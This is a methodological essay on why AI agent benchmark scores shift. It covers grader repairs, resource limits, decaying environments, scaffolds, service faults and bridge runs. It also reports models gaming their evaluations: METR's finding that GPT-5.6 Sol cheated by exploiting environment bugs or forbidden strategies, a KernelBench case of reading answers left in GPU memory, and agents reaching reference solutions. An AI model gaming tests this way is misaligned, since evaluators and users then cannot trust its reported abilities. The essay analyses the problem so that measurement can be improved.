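An evaluator can also check individual trials to see whether a higher memory limit repaired the environment or made the task easier. Raising the limit is a repair if a trial stayed well within the old limit except for one brief spike that ended it. If the newly successful trials use several times the specified memory from start to finish, the higher limit has made the task easier. The benchmark's designers may prefer the easier version, since few programmers work with so little memory, but its scores are not comparable with the old ones.

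Error counts alone can't distinguish a container that died during a brief spike from one that died because the agent chose a wasteful approach, since both are logged as infrastructure errors.

Anthropic recommends that benchmarks specify a guaranteed resource allocation and a higher kill limit for each task. The two should be far enough apart to absorb spikes in resource use, but close enough that scores at the two levels differ only by noise. Anthropic suggests a kill limit of three times the recommended amount for Terminal-Bench 2.0. It advises readers to be sceptical of leads under 3 points unless the resource settings are published and match.

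Anthropic develops one of the models ranked on these leaderboards, and it would benefit if evaluators adopted looser limits that suit its models or discounted a rival's narrow lead. The effect went in the same direction for several Anthropic models, though its size varied, and Anthropic says it has not rigorously tested other companies' models. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench later used the method to set limits for version 4.0, but the person who wrote Anthropic's post also ran that calibration, so it is not an independent check. Any evaluator with a cluster could repeat the experiment on other models.

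### Environments that decay

An environment can pass every test on release and fail later even if no one has edited it. The risk depends mostly on how much of the environment lies outside the container.

*DynamicMCPBench* (Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues, 2026) builds tasks on live online services that agents reach through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools. The researchers recorded agents completing tasks, then repeated the calls from 246 recordings without a model. Of the 938 calls that completed, only 33% gave the same result as before. Almost all the rest still worked but returned a different result, and 0.4% failed because a tool had changed its format or its data had disappeared. Another 320 calls failed for reasons the researchers could not determine.

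Results from developer tools were the same 90% of the time, but results from searches of scholarly and government sources were the same only 19% to 25% of the time. A changed result can make a stored reference answer wrong without any error appearing in the log, though it doesn't necessarily break the task.

Kamiński and colleagues avoid the problem by replaying recorded responses, which gives every model the same environment. But any call that the reference run didn't make returns an error, so an agent that approaches the task differently fails. The store of Go packages had the same weakness.

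Sealed containers last much better. Ding and colleagues re-ran 1,929 stored evaluations from the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that modifies its own code, on tasks from SWE-bench Verified. In 23 of them (1.2%), the verdict differed from the archived one in every re-run. Nine were on tasks whose tests fetch a web address, which the isolated containers could not reach. Seven followed a revision to the list of required tests. The other seven were on one task, had no identified cause and did not recur on a second machine. Using rebuilt containers changed 16 verdicts (0.8%), which could account for most of a 1-point difference between two scores.

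OSWorld has needed far more maintenance, because many of its tasks use live websites. Its developer, XLANG Lab, released it in April 2024 after spending more than 400 hours on four rounds of checks. The lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) describes what had gone wrong 15 months later. Shopping sites had started to block automated visitors or show them CAPTCHAs. One task asked for a file export that the website no longer offered, and others involved booking dates that had passed. Google Drive, which held the tasks' setup files, blocked all downloads when demand was too high. Some tasks went wrong at the start because the setup script moved the cursor before the word processor had finished loading.

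About ten people spent two months fixing some 300 reported problems. They replaced some websites with similar ones, extended booking periods from four months to eight or more, moved the files to another host and made the setup scripts wait for programs to load. XLANG Lab reports that, to keep scores comparable, it mainly changed the graders and reworded tasks only when necessary. Epoch AI, which inspected every task in a later version, reports that the revision changed most of the task instructions. If so, re-grading old trials could not have shown the revision's full effect.

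Epoch AI also found that the maintainers had changed another 10% of the instructions since the revision, that about 10% of tasks still depended on live internet data, and that about 10% had serious errors. It warns that fixing impossible tasks makes models appear to improve over time. Changes to the websites can have the opposite effect, since each new block or redesign makes some tasks harder. Without a bridge run, we can't tell how much of a change in OSWorld scores came from the models.

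The number of tasks can also differ between scores. Eight OSWorld tasks use Google Drive and often fail during setup, so XLANG Lab's *OSWorld* page allows evaluators to run either all 369 tasks or only the other 361. An agent that passes 217 tasks and fails all eight Google Drive tasks would score 58.8% on the full set and 60.1% on the smaller one.

Evaluators who run the reference solutions regularly and keep dated results can tell when a task's solution started to fail, and therefore which earlier scores are unaffected. Tasks that depend on the live internet need these runs most often.

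### State and answers left within reach

Decay usually lowers scores, but leftovers from earlier trials can raise them. For example, the version history gave Claude an advantage in Anthropic's internal tests. Zhu and colleagues describe another case in KernelBench, which tests models on writing fast code for graphics processors. The benchmark left the correct answers in the processor's memory, so a program could obtain them by reading beyond its own space.

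Anthropic advises starting each trial from a clean environment. To check this, an evaluator can run the reference solution, then run an agent that does nothing in the next trial. If that agent passes a task it should fail, work from the first trial has survived. This test won't reveal leftovers that help only an agent that looks for them, so it also helps to compare pass rates for early and late trials of the same task. If the rate rises during a run, later agents may be finding something that earlier ones left behind.

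Sometimes the environment gave agents access to the answer from the start. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* examined 3,810 passing trials from five sets of benchmarks and found that violations were concentrated around unintended access to reference solutions. Deleting the file that contains the answer may not be enough, because the agent may find the same information elsewhere. The paper therefore recommends testing such a repair with new agent runs, in the exact environment agents will encounter. In its three case studies, no agent reached the protected information after the final repairs, though agents that weren't tested might still do so.

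New runs also show whether honest agents can still solve the task. Maintainers sometimes cut off the network to stop agents from downloading the published fix for a bug. Ding and colleagues selected 11 Go tasks, and cutting off the network made the reference patch fail on eight of them. If a maintainer had released that repair without testing it, scores would have fallen both because agents could no longer look up the answer and because correct patches could fail.

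### The text of the environment

Agents also read text in the environment, such as the written policy, tool descriptions and tool error messages in τ-bench. Chen, whose study of the grader is discussed above, also tested whether the language of these texts affects the score.

Chen translated one text at a time into Chinese and left the other two in English. Names, order numbers and any values the tools require stayed in their original form. One agent, built on Qwen3.8-Flash, attempted 30 retail tasks with six models playing the customer, who wrote in either English or Chinese. Each combination ran three times, for a total of 1,080 trials per version of the environment.

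| Text in Chinese | Change in success, in points (95% interval) | Trials in which the agent stalled |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 9.8% |
| Tool descriptions | +9.6 (5.1 to 14.2) | 0.6% |
| Policy | +5.1 (0.8 to 9.4) | 2.6% |
| Error messages | +5.2 (1.3 to 9.1) | 4.5% |
| All three | +5.6 (0.5 to 10.7) | 1.8% |

An agent counted as stalled if it gave five or more consecutive replies of at most two tokens each, without using a tool. Translating only the tool descriptions raised success by 9.63 points and nearly eliminated stalling. The drop in stalled trials is about as large as the gain in success, so reduced stalling could explain most of the gain. The error messages had the smallest effect on stalling, although Chen had predicted that they would matter most.

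The English baseline trials ran at least a day before the trials of the translated versions, so a change in the provider's service could have caused part of the difference. The Chinese texts were also shorter, but padding all three to the English length had almost no effect on success.

Chen tested a change in the customer's language in both retail and the 50 airline tasks, and its effect on stalling differed. In retail, the agent stalled more often when the customer wrote in Chinese (13.1% of trials, against 6.5% in English). In the airline tasks, it stalled less often (4.3%, against 9.7%), and the success rate changed by −2.0 points, with an interval from −7.1 to 3.1. Chen did not repeat the translation of the tool descriptions in another domain, so nobody knows whether the gain of 9.63 points would occur there. An evaluator can't assume from one domain that a change in wording will have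 the same effect in another, or even an effect in the same direction.

If the translations are accurate, they gave the agent no new information and fixed no fault. Yet one of them was associated with a larger score change than Anthropic saw in its experiment when it removed every resource limit. Maintainers often reword tool descriptions and error messages as routine tidying and may not record the edits as a change to the benchmark. Evaluators can catch these edits by saving everything the agent reads in each run and comparing the saved text before they compare scores. If the wording has changed, they need to re-run the agent.

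## Checking the agent and the model

If the grader and the environment are sound, and chance is an unlikely explanation, the cause of a changed score lies in the agent, though not necessarily in the model. "The model" usually means its *weights*, the numbers it learned in training. An evaluator who has the files can check that two runs used the same weights, but for a model offered as a service, the evaluator has only a name and perhaps a version. In that case, the evaluator can hold everything else in the agent fixed and look for the traces that a change in each part would leave.

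| Part of the agent | What to hold fixed | Trace of a change |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffold | Version, tools, built-in instructions, step limit | Different kinds of failure, different numbers of steps |
| Context management | What the scaffold keeps, drops and summarises | Repeated work; early messages missing from later requests |
| Reasoning effort | The value sent with each request | More or fewer output tokens per step |
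| Output-token limit | The value sent with each request | Replies that break off, or errors for exceeding the limit |
| Refusals | Model version, safety filters, the scoring rule | Trials that end without an attempt |
| Service | Provider, route, numerical precision, dates | Stray characters; different results from two providers on the same day |

Some of these traces come from the incidents described below, and the others are inferences from how each part works.

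### The same model in different scaffolds

In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) ran two models in three open-source scaffolds on 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro, an extended version of Terminal-Bench. They kept the task instructions, tests, containers and 15-minute time limit the same, and made the built-in instructions nearly identical. Each scaffold kept its own tools, method of loading context and retry rules.

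| Scaffold | Qwen 3.6 Plus | MiniMax M2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Goose | 48% | 38% |
| OpenCode | 50% | 46% |
| OpenHands-SDK | 50% | 46% |

Within each model, the paired differences between scaffolds ranged from 0 to 8 points. The interval for the largest difference runs from 0 to 18 points, so even that one is borderline. The counts are also slightly uncertain, because in four of the six combinations the paper's breakdown of failures lists one or two fewer solved tasks than the pass rates imply, a difference of 2 to 4 points.

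Scaffolds may still matter, because these three had almost the same instructions and scaffolds with equal totals can have different strengths. On the eight tasks that required writing a program from scratch, OpenHands-SDK passed 69% of trials and the other two passed 38% each, though each scaffold had only 16 trials on these tasks.

The scaffolds also failed in different ways. OpenHands-SDK sometimes finished with a plausible but wrong solution (six trials with Qwen, eight with MiniMax), which the researchers never recorded for Goose or OpenCode. A similar difference between two runs is a reason to check the scaffold, even if the scores are nearly the same.

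OpenCode recorded about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose, but some of that gap may come from how the tokens were counted. Goose's total is roughly 560 to 750 tokens per turn, which is very little for a scaffold that has to resend its instructions and the conversation so far. Vats and Golev list differences in token accounting among the likely causes. Token counts are a useful trace only when the same software counts them the same way.

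A scaffold can also break even if nobody edits it. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, the paper that introduced HAL, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) report that several scaffolds stopped working after OpenAI removed one parameter from its API for o3 and o4-mini. They also discovered, after paying for the runs, that data leakage in one τ-bench scaffold had invalidated its results.

### What the scaffold lets the model remember

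A scaffold has much larger effects when it changes how much of its own earlier work the model can see. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, and its score depends on how efficiently the agent plays compared with people. On the same day in September 2026, the benchmark's organisers published scores of 62.7% and 99.9% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the lower score came from its Standard scaffold, in which the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The higher score came from the Provider Adapter scaffold, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests. This scaffold also uses *compaction*, which replaces a long conversation with a shorter version so that the work can continue.

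The two headline scores also differ in reasoning effort, the setting that controls how much the model reasons before it replies. The full results allow a comparison at equal effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

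The gap is 36 points at max effort and 45 at high effort. Effort seems to matter a lot in the Standard scaffold and hardly at all in the other, although scores there are so close to 100% that more effort could barely raise them. An evaluator who measured the effect of effort in only one scaffold would get a result that doesn't apply to the other.

Many news reports compared the 99.9% with a score of 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score came from the Standard scaffold, and that TNW's own launch coverage had made the same comparison. The like-for-like rise, from 7.8% to 62.7%, is still very large, but 37 points smaller than the reported one.

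OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), published before Astra's results, explains how a scaffold can have such an effect. The official scaffold discarded Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again from a record of past moves and some brief notes. The scaffold also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and compacted the conversation instead of dropping messages. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output tokens.

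OpenAI argues that evaluators should use these settings because it trains and deploys its models with them. ARC Prize wants every company's model to use the same minimal interface, and believes that a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games that way. OpenAI benefits from the higher score, but its argument is good if the aim is to predict how the models will perform for customers. The shared interface seems better for comparing companies' models. ARC Prize now publishes both scores and labels them.

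Compaction can also hurt performance. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes OpenAI's investigation of complaints about its coding agent, Codex. OpenAI's tests confirmed that performance fell as the number of compactions in a session rose, and more sessions were using compaction over time. Users could therefore see the agent get worse with no change to the weights.

### Effort, output limits and refusals

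The name of an effort setting doesn't specify a fixed amount of reasoning. In the HAL experiments, "high" gave Anthropic's models 4,096 reasoning tokens because that was the default in the software between the scaffold and the model, while OpenAI doesn't publish the budgets behind its settings. It is safest to record the value the scaffold actually sent and the number of output tokens per step. Kapoor and colleagues found that more effort lowered accuracy in the majority of their comparisons, though most of these had a single run per setting, so some of the drops may be due to chance.

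A limit on output tokens can cut off a model that reasons at length. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench report that Anthropic's Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens on its leaderboard run of version 4.0, against 6.5 billion for Opus 5, and sometimes exceeded its output limit. They say a setting that allows 128,000 output tokens might have helped, but they had not switched it on. Sonnet 5's score may therefore partly reflect the lower limit. If a later run with the setting on scored higher, the leaderboard would show an improvement for the same model.

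Many of the remaining errors in version 4.0 are refusals. A refusal may come from the model's weights or from a safety filter that the service applies, and the verdict is "failed" either way. The transcript usually shows that the agent made no attempt, but not always why. The maintainers removed two tasks because of refusals, which can raise the average score of any agent that refused them. The count of refusals should appear separately, because a refusal is a real failure for someone choosing a product but closer to a missing result for someone measuring ability.

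### Changes in products and services

Developers' incident reports are the best evidence that quality can fall while a model's weights stay the same. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published in April 2026, traces a month of complaints to three changes, mainly in the Claude Code product.

| Period in 2026 | What changed |
|---|---|
| 4 March to 7 April | The default reasoning effort went from high to medium |
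| 26 March to 10 April | After a session had been idle for an hour, a bug deleted older reasoning at every turn |
| 16 to 20 April | New built-in instructions limited the length of the model's messages |

The bug made Claude forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools. Benchmark trials rarely sit idle for an hour, so a test run would probably never have triggered it. Anthropic had tested the length limits internally for several weeks without finding a problem. It later removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. A drop on one test out of several is modest evidence, but restoring the old instructions had little downside.

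None of these changes affected the API. They could have lowered scores for an evaluator who tested Claude Code with its default settings, but not for one who called the model directly from a separate scaffold. Running the same tasks both ways is therefore a good way to tell a change in the product from a change in the API or the underlying model.

Faults can also occur in the service itself. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three that overlapped in August and September of that year:

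| Fault | Reach | Trace |
|---|---|---|
| Requests went to servers set up for much longer contexts | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, 16% in the worst hour | Worse answers, with no error message |
| A misconfiguration made unlikely tokens probable | Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, for three to nine days | Thai or Chinese characters in English replies, obvious syntax errors in code |
| A compiler bug sometimes dropped the most probable token | Haiku 3.5, and possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | Inconsistent: the same prompt could work once and then fail |

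A small share of requests can affect a large share of trials, because an agent makes many requests in each. If every request had an independent 0.8% chance of going to the wrong server, a third of trials with 50 requests would include at least one misrouted request. In practice, follow-up requests tended to go back to the same server, which would have confined the fault to fewer trials but made it worse in each.

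Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the decline that users were reporting. Anthropic attributes this to noisy evaluations and to Claude often recovering from isolated mistakes. A fault that Claude recovers from does not lower the score, but it may still add steps to the transcript. An evaluator who suspects a fault in the service should therefore search transcripts for stray characters and unexplained errors as well as compare pass rates.

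The misconfiguration and the compiler bug never reached the other companies that host Claude. The routing fault did, but on Amazon's service it peaked at 0.18% of requests. This suggests running the same model through two hosts on the same day. A clear difference in scores points to the service. Similar scores are weaker evidence that the service is working properly, because both hosts may have the same fault or the evaluator's sample may be too small to detect it.

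A model's name does not always identify its weights either. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replaced the weights behind a name without notice. They also warn that services such as OpenRouter, which pass requests on to many providers, may by default serve versions of a model at different numerical precisions under one name. Vats and Golev used OpenRouter's default routing, so even their controlled comparison may not have used the same version throughout. Specifying the provider and precision in the request avoids this where the service allows it.

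OpenAI's investigation of Codex is a good example of testing one layer at a time. Engineers ran evaluations on each type of hardware, found slight problems with some older machines and removed them. They also ran every recent version of the scaffold. They compared the exact tokens that reached the model under different versions of the API and found two extra line breaks, which did not affect performance. They also found a bug in how the service restricts the model's choice of tokens, which made replies switch language mid-sentence in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Tibo reports several small causes and gradual shifts in how people used the product, but no single large cause.

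In a similar episode on 12 September 2026, Tibo announced that his team had found and fixed several defects behind complaints about Astra, according to Sina's *OpenAI Codex产品负责人：已修复Astra多项质量问题，今日午夜前将重置* (2026). Scores obtained through Codex before the fixes may not match later ones, so the record of each run should include its date.

Evaluators can also monitor a service themselves by repeating a small fixed test. Tech Trenches' *Your LLM Fallback Covers One Failure in Three* describes LiveNerf, a public tracker that runs the same 78 questions on Claude Opus 5.5 every day through Claude Code, with a second model as a control. LiveNerf fixes the reasoning effort, so it could not detect a change to the default effort like the one in March. A monitor that uses the default would catch such a change but could not distinguish it from a fault in the service, so it makes sense to run both.

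### When a pass breaks the rules

Sometimes the agent's behaviour is on record and nobody disputes it, but the score depends on what the evaluator decides to call a pass. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. When it tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected cheating at a higher rate than for any public model it had run in the same scaffold. By cheating it means exploiting bugs in the evaluation environment or using strategies that the task forbids. METR (2026) gives three results from the same trials:

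| How METR counts the cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Sol's behavior is the same in all three rows. Only the scoring rule differs, and it changes the estimate by a factor of more than 20. METR cautions that none of the three estimates is a robust measurement of Sol's capabilities. The highest is far outside the range where METR trusts its tasks, and leaving out the cheating attempts removes all the data for several of the long tasks that most affect the estimate.

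Counting cheating as failure measures how much work the model completes as instructed, but it may understate the model's ability, since the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting cheating as success measures how often the model can get the grader to record a pass. If the model cheats most when a task is too hard for it, leaving out the trials where it cheated can inflate the score, as leaving out timeouts can.

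The scoring rule can therefore change which of two models scores higher. If a new model solves slightly fewer tasks honestly but cheats much more, its score falls under the strict rule and rises under the permissive one. The evaluator should state the rule, apply it to both models, and report how many trials it affects. Scores also depend on detection, because any cheating that reviewers miss counts as success under every rule.

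METR believes that the scaffold's prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can influence how often a model cheats, so the rate doesn't depend only on the weights. If the rate rises after someone rewrites the instructions, evaluators need to run the old and new models with the same wording before attributing the rise to training.

### What would show that the model changed

Ruling out other causes can still miss one that nobody thought of, so a claim that the model itself improved also needs positive evidence.

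The most direct comparison runs the old and new models on the same instrument, in the same scaffold, with the same settings and at about the same time. A fault that affects both models equally then cannot reverse their order. For example, the length limits in Claude Code lowered the scores of both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Such comparisons are uncommon. Kapoor and colleagues studied nine benchmarks and found only two on which anyone had tested at least four of the study's models in the same scaffold.

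But a shared scaffold may suit one model better than the other. Anthropic adjusts Claude Code for each new model before release, and OpenAI trains its models to work with retained reasoning. Running both models in a scaffold built for the new one favours the new one. A plain scaffold can also be unfair, because it penalises whichever model relies more on the missing features.

Repeating the comparison in a second scaffold is a sensible precaution. Qwen led MiniMax in every scaffold tested, by 10 points in Goose and by 4 in each of the others, but 50 tasks are too few to tell whether the size of the lead really varied. The evidence for Astra over Sol is much stronger. Astra led by 55 points in the Standard scaffold and by about 62 with retained reasoning and compaction. The second comparison is rough because Sol's score comes from the public games and Astra's from a restricted set. This mismatch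 probably understates the gap, since Sol did better on the public games than on the restricted ones in the official scaffold.

Gains on unpublished tasks help to rule out memorization, which probably helped GPT-5.2 on SWE-bench Verified. Terminal-Bench's maintainers removed two tasks from version 4.0 because their solutions were public. Comparing the gain on public tasks with the gain on unpublished tasks of the same kind is useful because a gain confined to the public tasks suggests exposure. Comparing a single model's scores on the two sets is less informative. Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the restricted ones, but the restricted games may be harder.

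Unpublished tasks also have weaknesses. Testing a hosted model sends the tasks to the company that runs it, so a private set becomes less private with use. A developer can also train on large numbers of similar tasks, which improves the model more on that type of task than on real work. Outsiders cannot check an unpublished benchmark's grader.

If separately built benchmarks agree, a fault in any one grader is unlikely to explain the result. METR relied on this reasoning when its own measurement of Sol failed. It judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks. Those scores came from OpenAI, which could choose what to share. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

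Benchmarks from different groups may also use the same scaffold or service. HAL ran its Generalist scaffold on three benchmarks, so a fault in that scaffold could have lowered all three scores and looked like independent confirmation that a model was weak. A fault in the service could do the same across every benchmark run that week.

It is more reasonable to expect different benchmarks to agree on the direction of a change than on its size. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) used results on a subset of tasks to predict agents' full scores on eight benchmarks. When the agents used a scaffold that was not used to build the predictions, the best method still put about 90% of pairs in the right order. But the predictions explained only 65% of the variation in scores, down from 90% when the same scaffolds could be used in both building and testing the predictions. The study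 tested subsets of one benchmark at a time, so it is only indirect evidence about agreement between different benchmarks.

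## Working out how much of a change each part explains

The checks often reveal more than one cause. Maintainers may have corrected a grader in the same month that a developer released a new model, and the evaluator must then work out how many points each change contributed. The evaluator first has to decide whether the old trials can still be used.

### Re-grade or re-run

Re-grading is enough only if the repair changes nothing the agent saw or could have responded to. The table applies this rule to common repairs.

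| What changed | What to do |
|---|---|
| Accepted answers, pass mark, or the parser that reads test results | Re-grade |
| Which tasks count | Average the stored verdicts again |
| Instructions, tool descriptions or error messages | Re-run |
| Tools, starting data or simulated customer | Re-run |
| Memory, time or step limits | Re-run |
| Tests that the agent can run during the trial | Re-run, because the agent may respond to the results |

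Only the affected tasks need new trials, but a few unchanged ones are worth re-running too, in case the service has changed since the original run. When a repair changes both the grader and the instructions, as many do, the evaluator can re-grade the old trials with the new grader before re-running the tasks with the new instructions. The re-grade shows how much the new grader changes the old trials' scores, and the rest of the change comes from the new instructions and chance.

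*Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?* (2026) re-graded 115,200 stored trials on two question-answering benchmarks with rules that accepted an answer in more places, such as the last line of the reply. The researchers set these rules in advance and confirmed that the original rules still gave the original scores. For each benchmark and rule, they also read 30 randomly chosen trials that had gone from fail to pass. One apparent gain of 4.14 points became a loss of 0.24 once the grader accepted answers without the expected tags, so the gain had come from formatting.

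In two of the same study's four setups, a trial stopped at the agent's first invalid action, so re-grading cannot show what the agent would have done next.

Some evaluation harnesses make re-grading easy. The UK AI Security Institute's *Scoring Workflow* describes a command in Inspect, the institute's evaluation software, that grades stored logs without generating new model output. The command uses the graders declared when the trials ran, so an evaluator measuring a repair needs to make sure it uses the corrected grader instead. Liu describes re-grading as a new measurement, because the result depends on whether the new code reads the old file correctly.

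### When a replay can stand in for the original trial

Many graders inspect the final state of the environment, but the stored record may contain only the agent's actions. The evaluator can rebuild the state by replaying the recorded tool calls in a clean copy of the environment, as Liu and Chen did for τ-bench. *Repair or Resample?* (2026), a study of debugging in systems of several agents, gives four conditions that guarantee a faithful replay:

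- The task, starting state, code and settings are the same as in the original trial.
- The software always does the same thing when given the same state and input.
- The record includes every model reply, tool result, outside input and scheduling decision that affected the state.
- Before returning a stored result, the replay checks that the request matches the recorded one and comes at the same point.

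A replay cannot measure the effect of a repair that would have changed the agent's decisions. If maintainers correct a tool that returned the wrong price, replaying the old calls gives responses the agent never saw, followed by actions it might not have taken had it seen them. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) points out that stored tool responses are not enough if the agent asks different questions.

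Some studies replay the start of a trial and then let the model continue. This makes the model another source of variation, so *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) measures how often the replayed actions match the originals.

Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, tested replays on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents write code to operate simulated apps. They took 71 failed trials of a GPT-4o agent and reran the recorded code in fresh copies of the environment, twice with the declared settings and twice with the random-number generator reset before every step. A trial counted as matching only if both attempts matched the original.

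| What had to match | Declared settings | Generator reset before every step |
|---|---|---|
| Printed output, database changes and verdict | 42 of 71 | 68 of 71 |
| Database changes and verdict | 66 of 71 | 70 of 71 |
| Verdict | 70 of 71 | 70 of 71 |

One trial exceeded its resource limits, so its end state is unknown. Most of the mismatches in printed output were harmless. In 25 trials, the replay first differed from the original in text about when a login token would expire, and 24 of these still ended with the right database changes and verdict.

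Four other trials had matching output and verdicts but different data in the simulated phone, including its text messages. Comparing verdicts alone would have missed this. A matching verdict is especially weak evidence here because all 71 trials were failures, and a trial can easily fail again for a different reason. An evaluator who tests a replay should include some trials that passed.

A replay can match on every check and still differ in ways that matter later. In one case, Liu and Lu sent the same password-reset request to two reconstructions of the same trial. The responses were identical, but the stored data differed because the random-number generators were at different positions. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) found a similar problem when restoring saved trials, where the final grades were also identical.

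The evaluator should check that the replay reproduces whatever the new grader will read. If the grader reads the database, the replayed database should match a stored copy. If nobody stored one, matching tool responses are the next best evidence, and Chen relied on them when correcting the τ-bench trials.

### Two models on two instruments

Suppose that both the model and the instrument have changed. There are four possible scores:

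| | Old instrument | New instrument |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | A | B |
| New model | C | D |

Usually only A and D are published, and the change that readers see is D − A. A bridge run of the old model on the new instrument supplies B. The change then splits into two parts:

D − A = (B − A) + (D − B).

B − A is how much the old model's score changes when the instrument changes, and D − B is how much the score on the new instrument changes when the model changes. The scaffold, settings and service have to be the same in all the runs, or these differences will include their effects too.

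The evaluator could also change the model first:

D − A = (C − A) + (D − C).

Here C − A is the effect of the model on the old instrument, and D − C is the effect of the instrument on the new model. The total is the same, but the split can be different. The difference between the two splits is the *interaction*:

interaction = (D − C) − (B − A) = D − C − B + A.

If the interaction is zero, the repair adds the same number of points to both models, and the order does not matter.

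In an invented example, the old model actually solves 40% of tasks and the new one solves 70%. The old grader fails 20% of each model's correct attempts but never passes an incorrect one. The repaired grader makes no errors.

| | Old instrument | New instrument |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 32% | 40% |
| New model | 56% | 70% |

The published score rises by 38 points, from 32% to 70%. If the repair is applied first, it accounts for 8 points and the model change for 30. If the model is changed first, that change accounts for 24 points and the repair for 14. The 6-point difference between the two orders is the interaction, which arises because strong agents gain more when false failures are removed.

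When the new instrument is more accurate, it makes sense to change the instrument first. The model effect is then free of the old instrument's errors, and in this example it equals the true gain of 30 points. This order also needs only three of the four scores. Averaging the two orders would give 11 points to the repair and 27 to the model, but splitting the interaction equally is only a convention.

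Measuring the interaction takes more data than measuring either effect alone. If each score comes from an independent run with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the difference between two scores has a standard error of 2.1 points. The interaction combines four scores, so its standard error is 3.0 points, and a measured interaction of 6 points would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0 to 12. Re-grading saved runs reduces this noise, and paired intervals help when the evaluator has to re-run the tasks.

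If the scaffold has also changed, there are eight combinations of old and new parts to score and six orders in which to make the changes. An evaluator who can do only a few runs should change one part at a time and state the order.

### When the old model is no longer available

If the developer has retired the old model, nobody can run it on the new instrument to measure B. Re-grading the old trials can still give B if someone kept them and the repair changed only the verdict rule. Otherwise, the stored results for each task may at least put bounds on B.

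Suppose the benchmark in the example has 100 tasks and the repair rewords 15 of them. The old model passed 30 of the 85 unchanged tasks and 2 of the 15 reworded ones. On the new instrument, it would still pass about 30 of the unchanged tasks and could pass any number of the reworded ones, so B is between 30% and 45%. The model effect, D − B, is between 25 and 40 points, and the instrument effect is between −2 and +13 points.

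Knowing more about the repair narrows the range. If the repair could only turn failures into passes, B is at least 32%, so the model effect is at most 38 points. If the repair reworded every task, the range is too wide to be useful.

The new model can still be run on the old instrument, provided that somebody has kept a working copy. This supplies C and gives the model effect on the old instrument, which is 24 points in the example. Estimating B from C takes a further assumption. If the old grader made no false passes and had the same false-failure rate for both models, then

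B = A × D/C = 32% × 70/56 = 40%.

The estimate is right here because the example was built that way. On real benchmarks, error rates often differ between agents.

Another option is to do a bridge run with a third model about as capable as the retired one. This assumes that the repair changes both models' scores equally, which is most plausible if they fail the same tasks for the same reasons.

### The reading test of 1986

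Educational testers had to solve this problem long before AI benchmarks. The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) tests national samples of American pupils aged 9, 13 and 17. Between 1984 and 1986, its reading scores appeared to fall sharply among the 9- and 17-year-olds. Rothman (1988), in *Drop in Scores On Reading Test Baffles Experts*, reported that officials doubted the result because the 13-year-olds' scores and the scores in other subjects looked normal, and neither test publishers nor state officials had seen a similar drop.

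The test had also changed. According to Education Week's *NAEP's 'Anomaly' Blamed on Changes In Test's Design* (1988), a review panel noted that pupils took it 22 days earlier in the year than in 1984 and had to answer more background questions. Many reading questions also appeared in different places in the test booklets. Beaton, Ferris and colleagues (1988), in *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly*, ruled out errors in sampling, scaling and quality control but could not estimate the effect of the changes from the existing data.

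NAEP therefore gave both the 1984 and the 1986 versions to samples of pupils in 1988, as a "bridge" between them. *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment* (Zwick, Beaton and colleagues, 1990) reported the analysis and advised, "When measuring change, do not change the measure." According to the summary in *‘Anomaly’ in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed* (Rothman, 1990), reading had declined slightly at all three ages between 1984 and 1986 and had recovered by 1988. The apparent large falls were probably due to pupils meeting the 1984 questions in a different context.

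The pupils of 1984 and 1986 took only their own year's version of the test. The pupils of 1988 stood in for both groups, much as a third model can stand in for a retired one. Correcting the 1986 scores this way requires assuming that the changes affected pupils the same way in 1986 as in 1988.

Some doubt remained about the cause. Jeanne Chall, a Harvard reading researcher on the review panel, had argued before the bridge results came out that the declines were real and reflected changes in teaching. *Future of NAEP Long-Term Trend Assessments* (Haertel, 2016) attributes much of the problem to the position and context of the questions but says the reasons may never be fully understood.

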